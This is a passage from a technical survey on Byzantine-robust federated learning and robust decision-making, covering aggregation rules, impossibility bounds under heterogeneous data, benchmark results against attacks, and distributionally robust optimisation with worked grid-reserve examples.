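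*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a less demanding region, the smallest ball containing all the honest vectors. Requiring the output to lie exactly inside this ball still leads to a limit that depends on the dimension. But if the output may lie in a ball with the same centre and c times the radius, an honest majority is enough in any number of dimensions.

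The best rule for this purpose achieves a c below √2, but it must compute a ball for every possible honest group, which means 4,845 balls in the example with 20 participants. Cambus and colleagues also prove values of c for simpler rules. With 4 liars among 20, c is 1.5 for averaging the set of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter, 2.7 for the geometric median and 4.3 for the medoid, which is the participant's vector with the smallest total distance to the others. Averaging the smallest-diameter set also requires searching through all the groups, so only the geometric median and the medoid are practical with many participants.

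The coordinate-wise median stays within the range of the honest values in each coordinate, but this guarantees only that its distance from the ball's centre is at most √d times the radius, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the radius.

The distance from an output in the enlarged ball to the honest average is at most c + 1 times the radius. The radius depends on the most distant honest vectors, so one hospital with unusual patients can enlarge the permitted region. The robustness coefficient instead uses the average squared distance, which a single participant among many affects less.

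### How this differs from robust mean estimation

*ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software library of aggregation rules and attacks, calls robust mean estimation a building block of robust federated learning. However, the guarantees in the two settings rest on different assumptions. The filters described earlier require the honest points to come from one distribution and to be numerous enough to represent it. The robustness coefficient requires no assumption about the distribution and applies to small sets of vectors as well as large ones.

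However, the error depends on how far apart the honest vectors are. If all participants draw their data from one distribution, this distance shrinks as each collects more records. For that case, with n participants holding m records each, Yin and colleagues show that training with the trimmed mean has an error of order α/√m + 1/√(nm), where α is the fraction of participants who lie. They also show that no method can do better when the loss is strongly convex. The coordinate-wise median adds a term of order 1/m, which matters when many participants have few records each. Both results omit the dependence on the number of parameters, which may not be optimal.

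The adversary also has more opportunities than in a single dataset, where the false points are in place before the analysis begins. In every round, a Byzantine participant sees the new parameters and all the honest gradients before choosing a new lie. Occasional failures would therefore add up over many rounds, but the inequality that defines the robustness coefficient holds for every set of vectors.

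| | Robust gradient descent (Allouah and colleagues) | Best enclosing-ball rule (Cambus and colleagues) | Training with the trimmed mean (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may alter | All messages from Byzantine participants, in every round | All vectors from Byzantine participants | All messages from Byzantine participants, in every round |
| Corruption budget | f of n participants, with f below n/2 | Fewer than n/2 participants | A fraction α of the participants, below 1/2 |
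| Honest inputs | Smooth losses; average squared distance between gradients and their mean at most G² | Any vectors | Independent draws from one distribution; strongly convex average loss; gradients with thin tails |
| Remaining error | Squared length of the gradient at most 4κG² after many rounds | Within √2 times the radius of the honest ball, measured from its centre | Of order α/√m + 1/√(nm) in the parameters, ignoring logarithms and the number of parameters, with high probability |

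High dimension also remains a problem, because the average squared distance adds up the differences in all coordinates and so can be very large for a model with many parameters. Boudou and colleagues define the coefficient more strictly, comparing the squared error with the largest variance in any one direction. Their preferred rule averages the group of n − f gradients for which that variance is smallest. This resembles the filter for single datasets, but it requires a search through every group of n − f gradients.

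### False messages and false data

A Byzantine participant can do everything a poisoned one can, so one might expect defences against Byzantine participants to be needlessly cautious when the only threat is false data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues found that false data alone can damage the training loss as much as Byzantine participants can, up to a constant factor. They studied losses that are close to their minimum wherever the gradient is small. With f poisoned participants, no method of the usual kind can guarantee a loss closer to the minimum than the order of (f/n)G²/μ, where μ relates the size of the gradient to the remaining loss. Training with the trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order against f Byzantine participants, if each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients. The lower bound comes from the two-scenario argument, with datasets chosen so that the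 server cannot tell whether participants who differ are honest or poisoned.

They also compared having some wholly false datasets with having a few false records in every dataset. If b of the m records at each participant are false, the additional error is of order (b/m)σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients from individual records. By these formulas, if 10% of the data is false, concentrating the false records in 10% of the hospitals is worse than spreading them evenly among all hospitals when the hospitals differ from one another more than the records within a hospital do.

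The two threats do differ in their effect on performance on new data. Boudou and colleagues' rates, given earlier, were f/(n − f) for poisoned participants and at least √(f/(n − 2f)) for Byzantine ones. These rates describe how much the model can depend on a single honest example, and a model that depends heavily on single examples may do badly on new data. Ignoring constants, with 5 liars among 15 participants the rate is 0.5 for poisoning and at least 1 for Byzantine participants. With 7 liars, the rates are 0.9 and at least 2.6.

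One reason is that the shape of the loss limits a poisoned participant's gradient, as noted earlier. The other is that a poisoned participant must choose its false data before training starts. A Byzantine participant has neither restriction, so it can watch the other messages and behave quite differently if a single honest record changes, which makes the whole result depend on that record.

This is consistent with the finding on training loss. That finding depends on how accurately the server estimates the right direction in each round, and false data can spoil that estimate as badly as false messages. Farhadkhani and colleagues also assume that honest participants draw new records in every round, so there is no fixed sample for the model to fit too closely.

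Boudou and colleagues proved the gap only when at least a third of the participants are lying. In a simulation with 15 participants, Byzantine behaviour did more harm than the worst false data for every number of liars from 1 to 7. But they built the simulation's data from the worst case in their proof, so the result shows that the gap can occur with few liars but doesn't show that it usually does.

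Cryptography can remove part of the threat. With a zero-knowledge proof, a participant can show that its gradient came from a dataset it committed to at the start, without revealing the dataset. A Byzantine participant can then do no more than one that computes its gradient correctly on poisoned data. The server still needs a robust aggregation rule, because the proof does not show that the data are true.

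### What happens when researchers attack the rules

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise objects in small photographs. They used two training methods and spread the data either evenly or unevenly among the participants, which made 2,040 settings in total. Some attacks manipulated the messages to ruin the model. Others were designed to make it give a chosen wrong answer to certain inputs, such as images containing a particular mark.

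The table shows averages over the attacks of each type. Without an attack, the average accuracy was 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs. The two methods marked with an asterisk are not among the rules above. One filters the updates along their direction of greatest variance, and the other compares them with an update that the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

| Rule | Accuracy on digits under manipulated messages | Accuracy on photographs under manipulated messages | Success rate of targeted attacks on digits |
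|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| MultiKrum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| Variance filter* | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| Trusted dataset* | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

On the digit task, four of the five robust rules did worse than the plain average against manipulated messages. This is compatible with the theorems, which limit only the worst case and allow large errors when honest gradients differ. Krum and MultiKrum were among the weakest rules against attempts to ruin the digit model but among the better ones against targeted attacks, so a rule's rank against one type of attack is a poor guide to its rank against the other.

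Uneven data made the defences much weaker. When participants sent one gradient per round, the median's accuracy on digits fell from 91.9% with evenly spread data to 52.3% with unevenly spread data. With the trusted dataset, accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data.

Most such experiments divide a standard dataset among dozens of simulated participants. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) instead used medical data that were already divided among real sources: four hospitals with heart disease records, six regions with breast cancer patients and six centres with skin lesion images. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, in a total of 54,214 training runs with eight rules.

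Some rules need more than four hospitals to handle even one liar. The original version of Krum, which counts one neighbour fewer than the version above, needs at least 2f + 3 participants, or five for one liar. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs 4f + 3, or seven for one liar. With four hospitals and one liar, the trimmed mean is the same as the median.

When a hospital attacks, the others lose its honest data and also receive its false messages. Malkani also separated these two effects, which other benchmarks mix, by measuring the first in control runs without that hospital. When the largest heart hospital attacked, the median's accuracy fell by about 19 points, nearly all of it because of the missing data. For the skin images, the median lost 7.5 points because the largest centre's data were missing and 3.8 because of its false messages. No aggregation rule can recover the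 information in the missing data.

Giving larger hospitals more weight can undo the protection. One hospital holds 53.4% of the skin images, so a median weighted by the number of images always equals that hospital's update, even when everyone is honest. When this hospital attacked, it lowered the weighted median's score by 25.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the unweighted median. The trimmed mean avoids this problem if the server counts hospitals equally when trimming and applies the weights afterwards. The attack then lowered the score by 3.0 points.

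Average accuracy across hospitals can hide serious damage at one of them. One subtle attack on the heart data hardly affected the worst-served honest hospital when the server used the plain average, but lowered that hospital's accuracy by 9.5 points when the server used the median. The median also did worse than the plain average on the skin images when nobody attacked. It gave the largest centre about half its normal influence, because that centre's updates differed most from the rest. The median scored 44.3%, compared with 49.6% for the plain average and 49.4% for centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result. The models in these tests were linear, so the figures may differ for larger networks.

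## What is lost when the honest parties' data differ?

Suppose two hospitals help to train a model that recommends drug doses, and one of them treats only children. Its honest gradient can look exactly like a false one, as could the gradient from the hospital with older patients in the earlier example on filtering. If the server drops unusual gradients, the model may recommend the wrong doses for children, but if it keeps them, it may accept a false one.

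Even when every participant is honest, differences in their data can make an aggregation rule return a poor result. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which 11 participants send −1 and 10 send 1. The average is −0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1, the same result they would give without the ten participants who sent 1.

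### Two constants for heterogeneity

The guarantee for robust gradient descent in the previous section assumed that the honest gradients have an average squared distance of at most G² from their mean, whatever the parameters are. This assumption fails for one of the simplest learning tasks, fitting a line by least squares. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show this with two honest participants, each with one record (x, y) and the loss ½(θx − y)². The first has the record (1, 0), which gives the gradient θ, and the second has the record (0, 1), which gives the gradient 0. The average gradient is θ/2, and the average squared distance from it is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² if θ is large enough.

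A weaker assumption lets the honest gradients gᵢ differ more where their average g is longer:

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over the honest participants ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

In the example, ‖g‖² is also θ²/4, so the assumption holds with G = 0 and B = 1. g is zero at the best parameters for the honest group as a whole, so G limits how large individual participants' gradients can be there. B limits how much their losses can differ in steepness.

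Gaucher and colleagues prove that for convex losses with a strongly convex average, B² = 2Δ²/μ² is large enough, where Δ is the largest difference in curvature between two honest losses and μ is the smallest curvature of their average. In least squares, the curvature depends only on the inputs. Hospitals with similar patients but different outcomes can therefore have a large G and a small B, while B tends to be larger if the patients differ.

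### A lower breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any finite error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²),

where f is the number of liars among n participants. Even below this limit, no method can guarantee that the honest participants' average loss ends up closer to its minimum than

G²/(8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

Both results hold even for smooth, strongly convex losses, which are among the easiest to minimise. The table shows the second factor for 20 participants.

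| Liars | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.5 | No guarantee possible |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3 | No guarantee possible |
| 7 | 1.2 | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible |
| 9 | 4.5 | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible |

The breakdown point is the usual one half when B = 0 but falls to one third when B = 1. At B = 1, the factor rises from 0.5 with four liars to 3 with six, and no method can tolerate seven.

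Suppose that 20 hospitals want to estimate the effect of a drug. Seven lie, and six of the 13 honest ones have never used the drug, so their gradients are zero whatever the estimate is. The other seven honest hospitals share the same loss, which is smallest at the true effect. The liars send gradients of that loss shifted so that it is smallest at some other value. The server receives seven gradients from each version of the loss, so by the two-scenario argument its estimate can be arbitrarily far off, even though most of the hospitals are honest. The honest gradients satisfy the assumption with G = 0 and B² = 6/7, so B = 1 does not rule this case out.

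The full proof uses three groups with quadratic losses. The first f participants have the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖², the last f have (α/2)‖θ‖², and the n − 2f in between have the flatter loss ‖θ‖²/(2K). If the first group is lying, the best answer is 0. If the last group is lying, the best answer lies between 0 and z, and moves closer to z as the middle losses get flatter. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so in at least one of them its error grows with ‖z‖². G limits how far z can be from 0, and B limits how much flatter the middle losses can be than the outer ones. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), the adversary can make both K and z as large as they like. Below that threshold, choosing a large permitted value of K gives the error formula.

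### What known methods achieve

If the aggregation rule has robustness coefficient κ and κB² is below 1, robust gradient descent ends with an excess training loss of at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)). With the smallest conceivable coefficient, f/(n − 2f), this bound would be four times the lower bound and hold up to the breakdown point. But Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with that coefficient.

Of the rules in the previous section's table, Huber's estimate for vectors has the smallest proved coefficient, κ = 2f/(n − 3f). With 20 participants and B = 1, it meets the condition κB² < 1 for up to three liars, while the impossibility result applies from seven. Neither theorem settles the cases of four, five or six liars. MultiKrum's proved bound on κ is 4.43 for four liars, which gives a guarantee only if B is below 0.48.

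Liars can also slow training. In the theorem, the number of rounds is proportional to 1/(1 − κB²), so it doubles when κB² rises from zero to one half. Faster methods exist, but Gaucher and colleagues can prove them safe only against fewer liars. Suppose the largest curvature of the loss is 100 times the smallest. Ignoring constants, their accelerated method needs about 10 rounds where plain gradient descent needs 100, but in the worst case it tolerates only about one liar in 1,000 participants, while plain gradient descent tolerates about one in 100.

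Allouah and colleagues compared theory and practice by training a linear regression model with seven honest and three Byzantine participants. Each honest participant held a single record, to make their data as different as possible. The Byzantine participants tried four attacks. One reversed the sign of the gradient, one copied an honest participant, and two added a small, consistent bias in every round. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, and training still succeeded.

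The older theory could not explain this success because least squares generally has no finite G. The newer assumption covers least squares, but a guarantee against three dishonest participants in ten would require B² to be below 1.33, which is unlikely when each participant has only one record. The experiment therefore gives more reason to think that these four attacks were milder than the worst case than to think that three dishonest participants in ten are harmless.

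In another test, the older theory was too optimistic. Ten honest participants each held images of a single handwritten digit, and between one and nine liars reversed their gradients. Four rules, each combined with mixing, failed once liars made up more than a quarter of the participants. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. In a regression test with 20 honest participants, the new error bound grew with the share of liars in much the same way as the measured error, but it was far too high. When liars made up more than a quarter of the participants, the bound exceeded the loss before training.

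Participants usually compute their gradients on a random sample of their records, which adds noise to the differences between those gradients. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the final error into a part that shrinks with more computation and a part that does not. If noise dominates, halving the first part takes four times as many gradients for strongly convex losses and 16 times as many for non-convex ones. The second part, measured by the length of the final gradient, is at least of order √κ·G.

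Shi and colleagues also designed methods that match these limits up to logarithmic factors, but all their results assume B = 0. Gaucher and colleagues report that part of the original error analysis holds only if the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is bounded, and that a corrected version was not yet public.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) extends the theory to B above zero. It shows that sampling noise no longer adds to the permanent error if participants send running averages of their recent gradients. The error due to heterogeneity remains, and the squared length of the final gradient can still be of the order of κG²/(1 − κB²). The paper proves that this bound cannot be improved if only κ is known about the rule. The proof uses an artificial rule that always makes the largest error κ allows, so a real rule may do better.

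Overestimating the number of liars also weakens the guarantee. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that a rule built to withstand f̂ liars has a coefficient of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂) when only f participants lie. With 20 participants and a rule built to withstand eight liars, this lower bound is 0.8 if two lie and 0.67 if nobody does. For a rule built to withstand two liars, it is 0.13 when two lie.

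### Redundancy

When up to f of the n participants may lie, the server can recover the exact optimum if and only if any n − 2f honest participants have the same best answer as all the honest participants together. This condition is called 2f-redundancy. The number is n − 2f because at least n − f participants are honest, but the server cannot tell which. Any group of n − f may include f liars, so the remaining n − 2f must be enough to determine the answer.

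Engineers can build this redundancy into a set of sensors. Suppose a cooling system has two pipes, with flows of 30 and 50 litres a minute. Four meters measure the first flow, the second flow, their sum and their difference, so the correct readings are 30, 50, 80 and 20. Any two of these determine both flows. If the first meter falsely reads 10, the other three readings still fit flows of 30 and 50. A single false reading can never be consistent with two of the others, because those two are correct and already determine both flows. With two meters on each pipe instead, the operator would see readings of 10 and 30 for the first pipe and could not tell which was false.

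Real meters are never exact, so different pairs give slightly different answers. The approximate redundancy condition from Liu and colleagues, given earlier, therefore lets the best answers for different groups differ by up to ε, and guarantees an error of at most 2ε. They also prove that no deterministic method can guarantee an error of at most ε without this condition.

*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2020) uses the exact condition in a method that needs no server. In each round, every participant ignores the f estimates furthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then moves to the nearest point that is optimal for its own data. This works because under 2f-redundancy the best answer for the honest group is also a best answer for each honest participant. The proof also requires f/(n − f) to be below (√(1 +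 μ/L) − 1)², where L limits how fast each honest gradient can change. That limit is at most about 0.17, so the guarantee covers no more than two liars among 20 participants.

| | Robust gradient descent (Allouah and colleagues) | The same with running averages (Ruan and colleagues) | Method without a server (Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may alter | All messages from Byzantine participants, in every round | All messages from Byzantine participants, in every round | All messages from Byzantine participants, including different messages to different recipients |
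| Corruption budget | f below n/2, with κB² below 1 | f below n/2, with κB² below a constant | f/(n − f) below (√(1 + μ/L) − 1)² |
| Honest inputs | Heterogeneity limited by G and B; smooth, strongly convex average loss | Heterogeneity limited by G and B; smooth average loss; gradient noise with bounded variance | 2f-redundancy; smooth, convex losses with a strongly convex average |
| Remaining error | Excess training loss of at most κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) after many rounds | Squared gradient length of order κG²/(1 − κB²) on average, after many rounds | None after many rounds |

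Redundancy is much harder to arrange in machine learning, because participants such as hospitals do not choose their patients. If only f honest hospitals have seen a certain disease, the other n − 2f have no data on it and cannot determine the right answer, so the condition fails. The condition can hold only if at least f + 1 honest hospitals have seen the disease. Liu and colleagues note that 2f-redundancy holds if all participants' data come from the same distribution and each participant's loss is the average over that whole distribution. In practice, participants have finite samples, usually from different distributions.

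Without redundancy, a method may only be able to minimise a weighted version of the honest participants' total loss. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) describes a result by Su and Vaidya for models with a single parameter. If f participants lie, the best possible guarantee is that all but f of the honest ones receive a meaningful weight. With 16 honest hospitals and four liars, four of the honest hospitals may therefore have no influence on the answer.

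### Rare but genuine cases

Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment in which every participant was honest. They divided images of handwritten digits among 20 participants and made each successive digit rarer than the one before. When every participant had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules reached an accuracy of about 98%. When the participants had different digits, averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. Those three rules produced models that had learned only the two or three most common digits, and their scores were this high only because the common digits dominated the test.

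An attacker can make this worse with what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, in which every liar copies the messages of one honest participant and so gives that participant far too much influence. No filter can tell the copies from the honest messages, because they are identical. With five liars among 25 participants whose data differed, accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the median and 93% with the plain average.

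The honest participants that robust methods exclude may be the ones who need the model most. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Touat and colleagues that standard robust methods can exclude honest participants with rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) calls the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness fundamental. Privacy protection makes the problem harder by adding noise to the gradients. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) proposes future research on rules that can distinguish noisy minority gradients from attacks.

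Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, divides the messages into random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. In the example with 21 participants, many pairs would contain a 1 and a −1 and so average to 0. But one liar spoils a whole group. If 20 participants, four of them liars, are divided into seven groups of up to three, the liars may spoil four of the groups. The guarantee holds only on average over the random groupings, so an unlucky grouping can still give a bad result.

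Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids this randomness. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues tested it with four liars among 17 participants who had very different collections of digits. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without liars, plain averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
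| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Mixing helped every rule, but a gap of about 20 points or more remained. The figures also somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because they give the best accuracy reached at any point in training, and a server without trusted test data could not determine when to stop.

Mixing has a weaker guarantee when liars are numerous. It changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With one liar among 100 participants, this lowers Krum's proved bound from 5.9 to 0.56, but with four among 20 it raises the bound from 7.8 to 17.5. Mixing also does not protect an honest participant whose vector is far from all the others. That vector is not among anyone else's nearest neighbours, so it enters only that participant's own average, which the rule may then discard.

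Centred clipping keeps every message but limits how far each can be from a guess of the average. Any message further away than a chosen radius is pulled back to that radius, so four liars among 20 participants can contribute at most a fifth of the radius to the result. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests with differing data, clipping matched plain averaging when nobody lied and reached 91.5% under the mimic attack. But the server must choose the radius without knowing how far apart the honest participants are. A small radius also clips the messages of unusual honest hospitals, while a large one gives liars more influence.

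A larger model can sometimes remove the conflict between honest participants. If it has enough parameters to fit all their data at once, they share a best answer and G can be zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum, as long as the fraction of liars is small compared with 1/B². That optimum fits the honest training records perfectly, but the model may still do badly on new patients, especially those of a kind that few hospitals have seen.

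## What can be promised about a decision based on unreliable forecasts or feedback?

A model or an estimate is usually a step towards a decision. A grid operator, for example, forecasts tomorrow's demand to decide how much generating capacity to reserve. The forecast may be wrong by chance or because somebody has tampered with the data behind it, and the operator has to decide before finding out.

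### Uncertainty sets

Robust optimisation replaces the single forecast with an uncertainty set, which contains every value against which the operator wants protection. It then chooses the action with the best worst case:

minimise over x the largest value of f(x, p) for any p in the set,

where f(x, p) is the cost of action x if the true value is p.

Suppose the forecast is 100 megawatts and the operator uses the set of possible demands from 90 to 110. Each megawatt of reserve costs €1,000, and the operator must cover any shortfall with emergency power at €3,000 per megawatt. A reserve of 100 megawatts costs €100,000 if the forecast is right, but €130,000 in total if demand is 110. A reserve of 110 costs €110,000 for every demand in the set, which is the lowest worst-case cost of any reserve.

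This guarantee covers every demand level in the set and no others. If demand is 130 megawatts, the operator pays €170,000 or, if there is no emergency power to buy, cuts off customers who use 20 megawatts in total. Widening the set to 70–130 megawatts would cover that case, but the operator would then pay for 130 megawatts every day, including the many days when demand is close to 100.

A budgeted set, which Bertsimas and Sim proposed in 2004, can be cheaper. Suppose the forecast is the sum of forecasts for 100 districts, each of 1 megawatt with a possible error of 0.1. Demand reaches 110 megawatts only if all 100 forecasts are too low by the full amount. If the set allows at most 30 forecasts to be wrong, demand cannot exceed 103 megawatts, and planning for 103 instead of 110 saves €7,000 a day. Even if every forecast can be wrong, the chance of exceeding 103 is at most 1.1% as long as the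 errors are independent and average zero. That bound may not hold if a heatwave raises demand everywhere at once, or if an attacker who controls the forecasting software falsifies all 100 forecasts.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, show that choosing the size of a set can be hard. In their simulation, a buyer had to meet a requirement from 50 items at uncertain prices. They built sets of various sizes around the average of 4,000 simulated price lists and tested the resulting decisions on 1,000 others. The sets that best balanced average and worst-case cost contained none of the simulated price lists, so the formal guarantee did not apply to any of them. With 50 prices, almost every list is far from the average, for the same reason that honest points in high dimensions are far from their mean.

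An operator who can add capacity during the day needs a smaller set in the morning. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this adaptivity in *Robust Processing and Learning* and use "robustness" only for decisions that must hold without further adjustment.

### Small shifts and gross errors

If the operator cares about the average cost over many days, the uncertain quantity is the whole distribution of demand. Distributionally robust optimisation picks the action whose worst-case average cost over a set of distributions is lowest. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the term "distributional robustness" to Huber's work on outliers.

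The set is often a ball around the recorded data, containing every distribution within a distance ρ of them. The distance is commonly the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move the data to turn one distribution into the other. If a meter reads 1 megawatt too low on each of 100 days, the true data are at most 1 megawatt from the records, so a ball with ρ = 1 megawatt contains them.

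A single gross error requires a much larger ball. If a typing mistake turns one day's demand from 100 into 1,000 megawatts in 100 days of data, the distance is 900/100 = 9 megawatts. A ball large enough to contain the true data then also contains a distribution in which demand is 9 megawatts higher every day. An adversary can make the necessary ball as large as they like by entering a larger number. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, note that in some simple regression problems false data can make the excess risk of the ordinary method infinite.

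Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, discuss another distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each value is under two distributions. A ball defined by this divergence protects well against chance variation in a finite sample. But if demand varies continuously, even a tiny measurement error can put the true distribution outside every such ball.

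Bennouna and Van Parys therefore combine several kinds of protection. Their set allows a small error in every record, within known limits, and arbitrary errors in a fraction α of the records. For a given action, the worst average cost over this set is

(1 − α) × (average cost of the most expensive 1 − α of the records) + α × (worst possible cost),

where the cost of each record is the highest that its measurement error could conceal. In other words, the adversary replaces the cheapest records with the worst case.

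Suppose the operator has records for 20 days, all showing demand of at most 109 megawatts. The meter can be off by 1 megawatt, one record may be false, and demand can never exceed 130 megawatts. With a reserve of 110 megawatts, 19 of the days cost €110,000 each and the day with the false record costs at most €170,000, so the average is at most €113,000 a day. Each further megawatt of reserve would add €1,000 to this worst-case average and save α × €3,000, where α is the share of records that may be false, so it is worthwhile only if α is above one third.

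Bennouna and Van Parys prove that any method with the same guarantee must give an estimate of the loss that is at least as high. The full version adds a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r to account for sampling error. With T records, the probability that the true average loss exceeds the estimate is then at most of order e^(−rT). But the estimate still includes a term for the worst possible loss, however many records there are. If the worst case is an explosion, this term can make up most of the estimate, and if the possible loss has no upper limit, there is no finite guarantee.

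The formula treats suspicious data in the opposite way from the filters described earlier, which remove extreme records. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) calls this a dichotomy between the two fields. Bennouna and Van Parys explain that no record can be called an outlier without an assumption about the honest data, such as a bounded variance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) distinguishes contamination that occurs before the decision from changes that occur after it. The operator should ignore a past reading of 130 megawatts if a broken meter produced it, but should prepare for another if the cause was a heatwave, which may happen again.

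Nietert and colleagues limit the damage from false records by assuming that the variance is bounded. Their set contains every distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction that lies within ρ of the data once a fraction ε is left out. If the loss of the best decision changes at most L times as fast as the data, the excess risk is of order L(ρ + √(dε)), where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the second term is 10L. They prove that no method can do better in general, although the bound improves if the loss depends on only a few features of the data.

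Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue against using a single set to cover both false records and later changes. They prove that as ρ, the size of the later shift, shrinks to zero, the combined method comes to emphasise the largest losses, so false records can still mislead it. Their own method handles the two problems separately. For linear models with suitable losses, protecting against the later shift amounts to adding a penalty proportional to ρ and to the length of the weight vector. The rest is ordinary training on the contaminated data, with a filter at each step to estimate the required average over the honest inputs. The resulting error grows with √ε but not with the dimension.

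| | Combined set (Bennouna and Van Parys) | Outlier-robust ball (Nietert and colleagues) | Separate treatment (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may alter | Every record slightly, and some records completely | The data by ρ on average, and some of them completely | Some training records completely; conditions may also shift by ρ after training |
| Corruption budget | A fraction α of the records | A fraction ε of the data, at most 0.49 | A fraction ε of the records |
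| Honest inputs | Independent draws from one distribution; bounded loss | Variance at most 1 in every direction; loss of the best decision changes at most L times as fast as the data | Input variance at most σ² in every direction; linear model; convex loss with slope at most ζ |
| Remaining error | True average cost no higher than the quoted one, except with probability of order e^(−rT) | Excess risk of order L(ρ + √(dε)) | Worst-case average loss within the order of σζ√ε·‖w‖ of the minimum, with high probability, where w is the best weight vector |

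All three guarantees concern averages. The average of €113,000 in the example allows for a shortfall of 20 megawatts one day in twenty.

### Forecasts without a valid error bound

The quality of a robust decision depends on the size of its set, and many forecasts come with no reliable information about how large that set should be. Kurtz and van Parys call a prediction "wild" if it is usually accurate but has no proven error bound, or only one too large to be useful. They give neural networks and other modern machine-learning models as examples.

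Their method, Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization (GARO), considers all set sizes at once. Let γ be the size of the set, so that γ = 10 means demand between 90 and 110. The adversarial regret of a decision at size γ is its worst-case cost over that set, minus the lowest worst-case cost any decision could achieve for the same set. The table shows this regret in thousands of euros for the reserve example.

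| Reserve | γ = 0 | γ = 10 | γ = 20 | γ = 30 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 110 MW | 10 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 120 MW | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 130 MW | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Each reserve is the best choice for one set size. GARO picks a reserve of 120 megawatts because the adversarial regret of that reserve never exceeds €20,000. An operator who knew in advance that the forecast would be wrong by at most 15 megawatts could guarantee a cost of at most €115,000, so if the error stays within that limit, a reserve of 120 megawatts costs at most €135,000. The operator can rely on this bound without knowing any probabilities or guessing the size of the error beforehand.

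In general, GARO finds the decision x with the smallest α for which

(adversarial regret of x at size γ) ≤ α × φ(γ) for every γ in a chosen range.

In the example, φ is 1. If φ(γ) is instead the lowest achievable worst-case cost, α limits the relative gap between a decision's cost and that minimum. The best reserve is then about 118 megawatts, which never costs more than 18% above the minimum.

The operator still has to choose the range. If demand could be any amount above the forecast, the adversarial regret of every fixed reserve would grow without limit, and φ would have to grow with γ. Kurtz and van Parys also do not promise that α will be small, and when it is large, no single decision does well at every set size.

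Ordinary regret, an older criterion, compares the decision with the best choice for the actual demand. Minimising it for demand between 70 and 130 megawatts gives a reserve of 110 megawatts, because money wasted on a quiet day is weighted as heavily as losses from a shortage. The worst-case cost is then €170,000, compared with €150,000 for GARO's choice. Kurtz and van Parys give an example in which minimising ordinary regret offers less protection than trusting the forecast.

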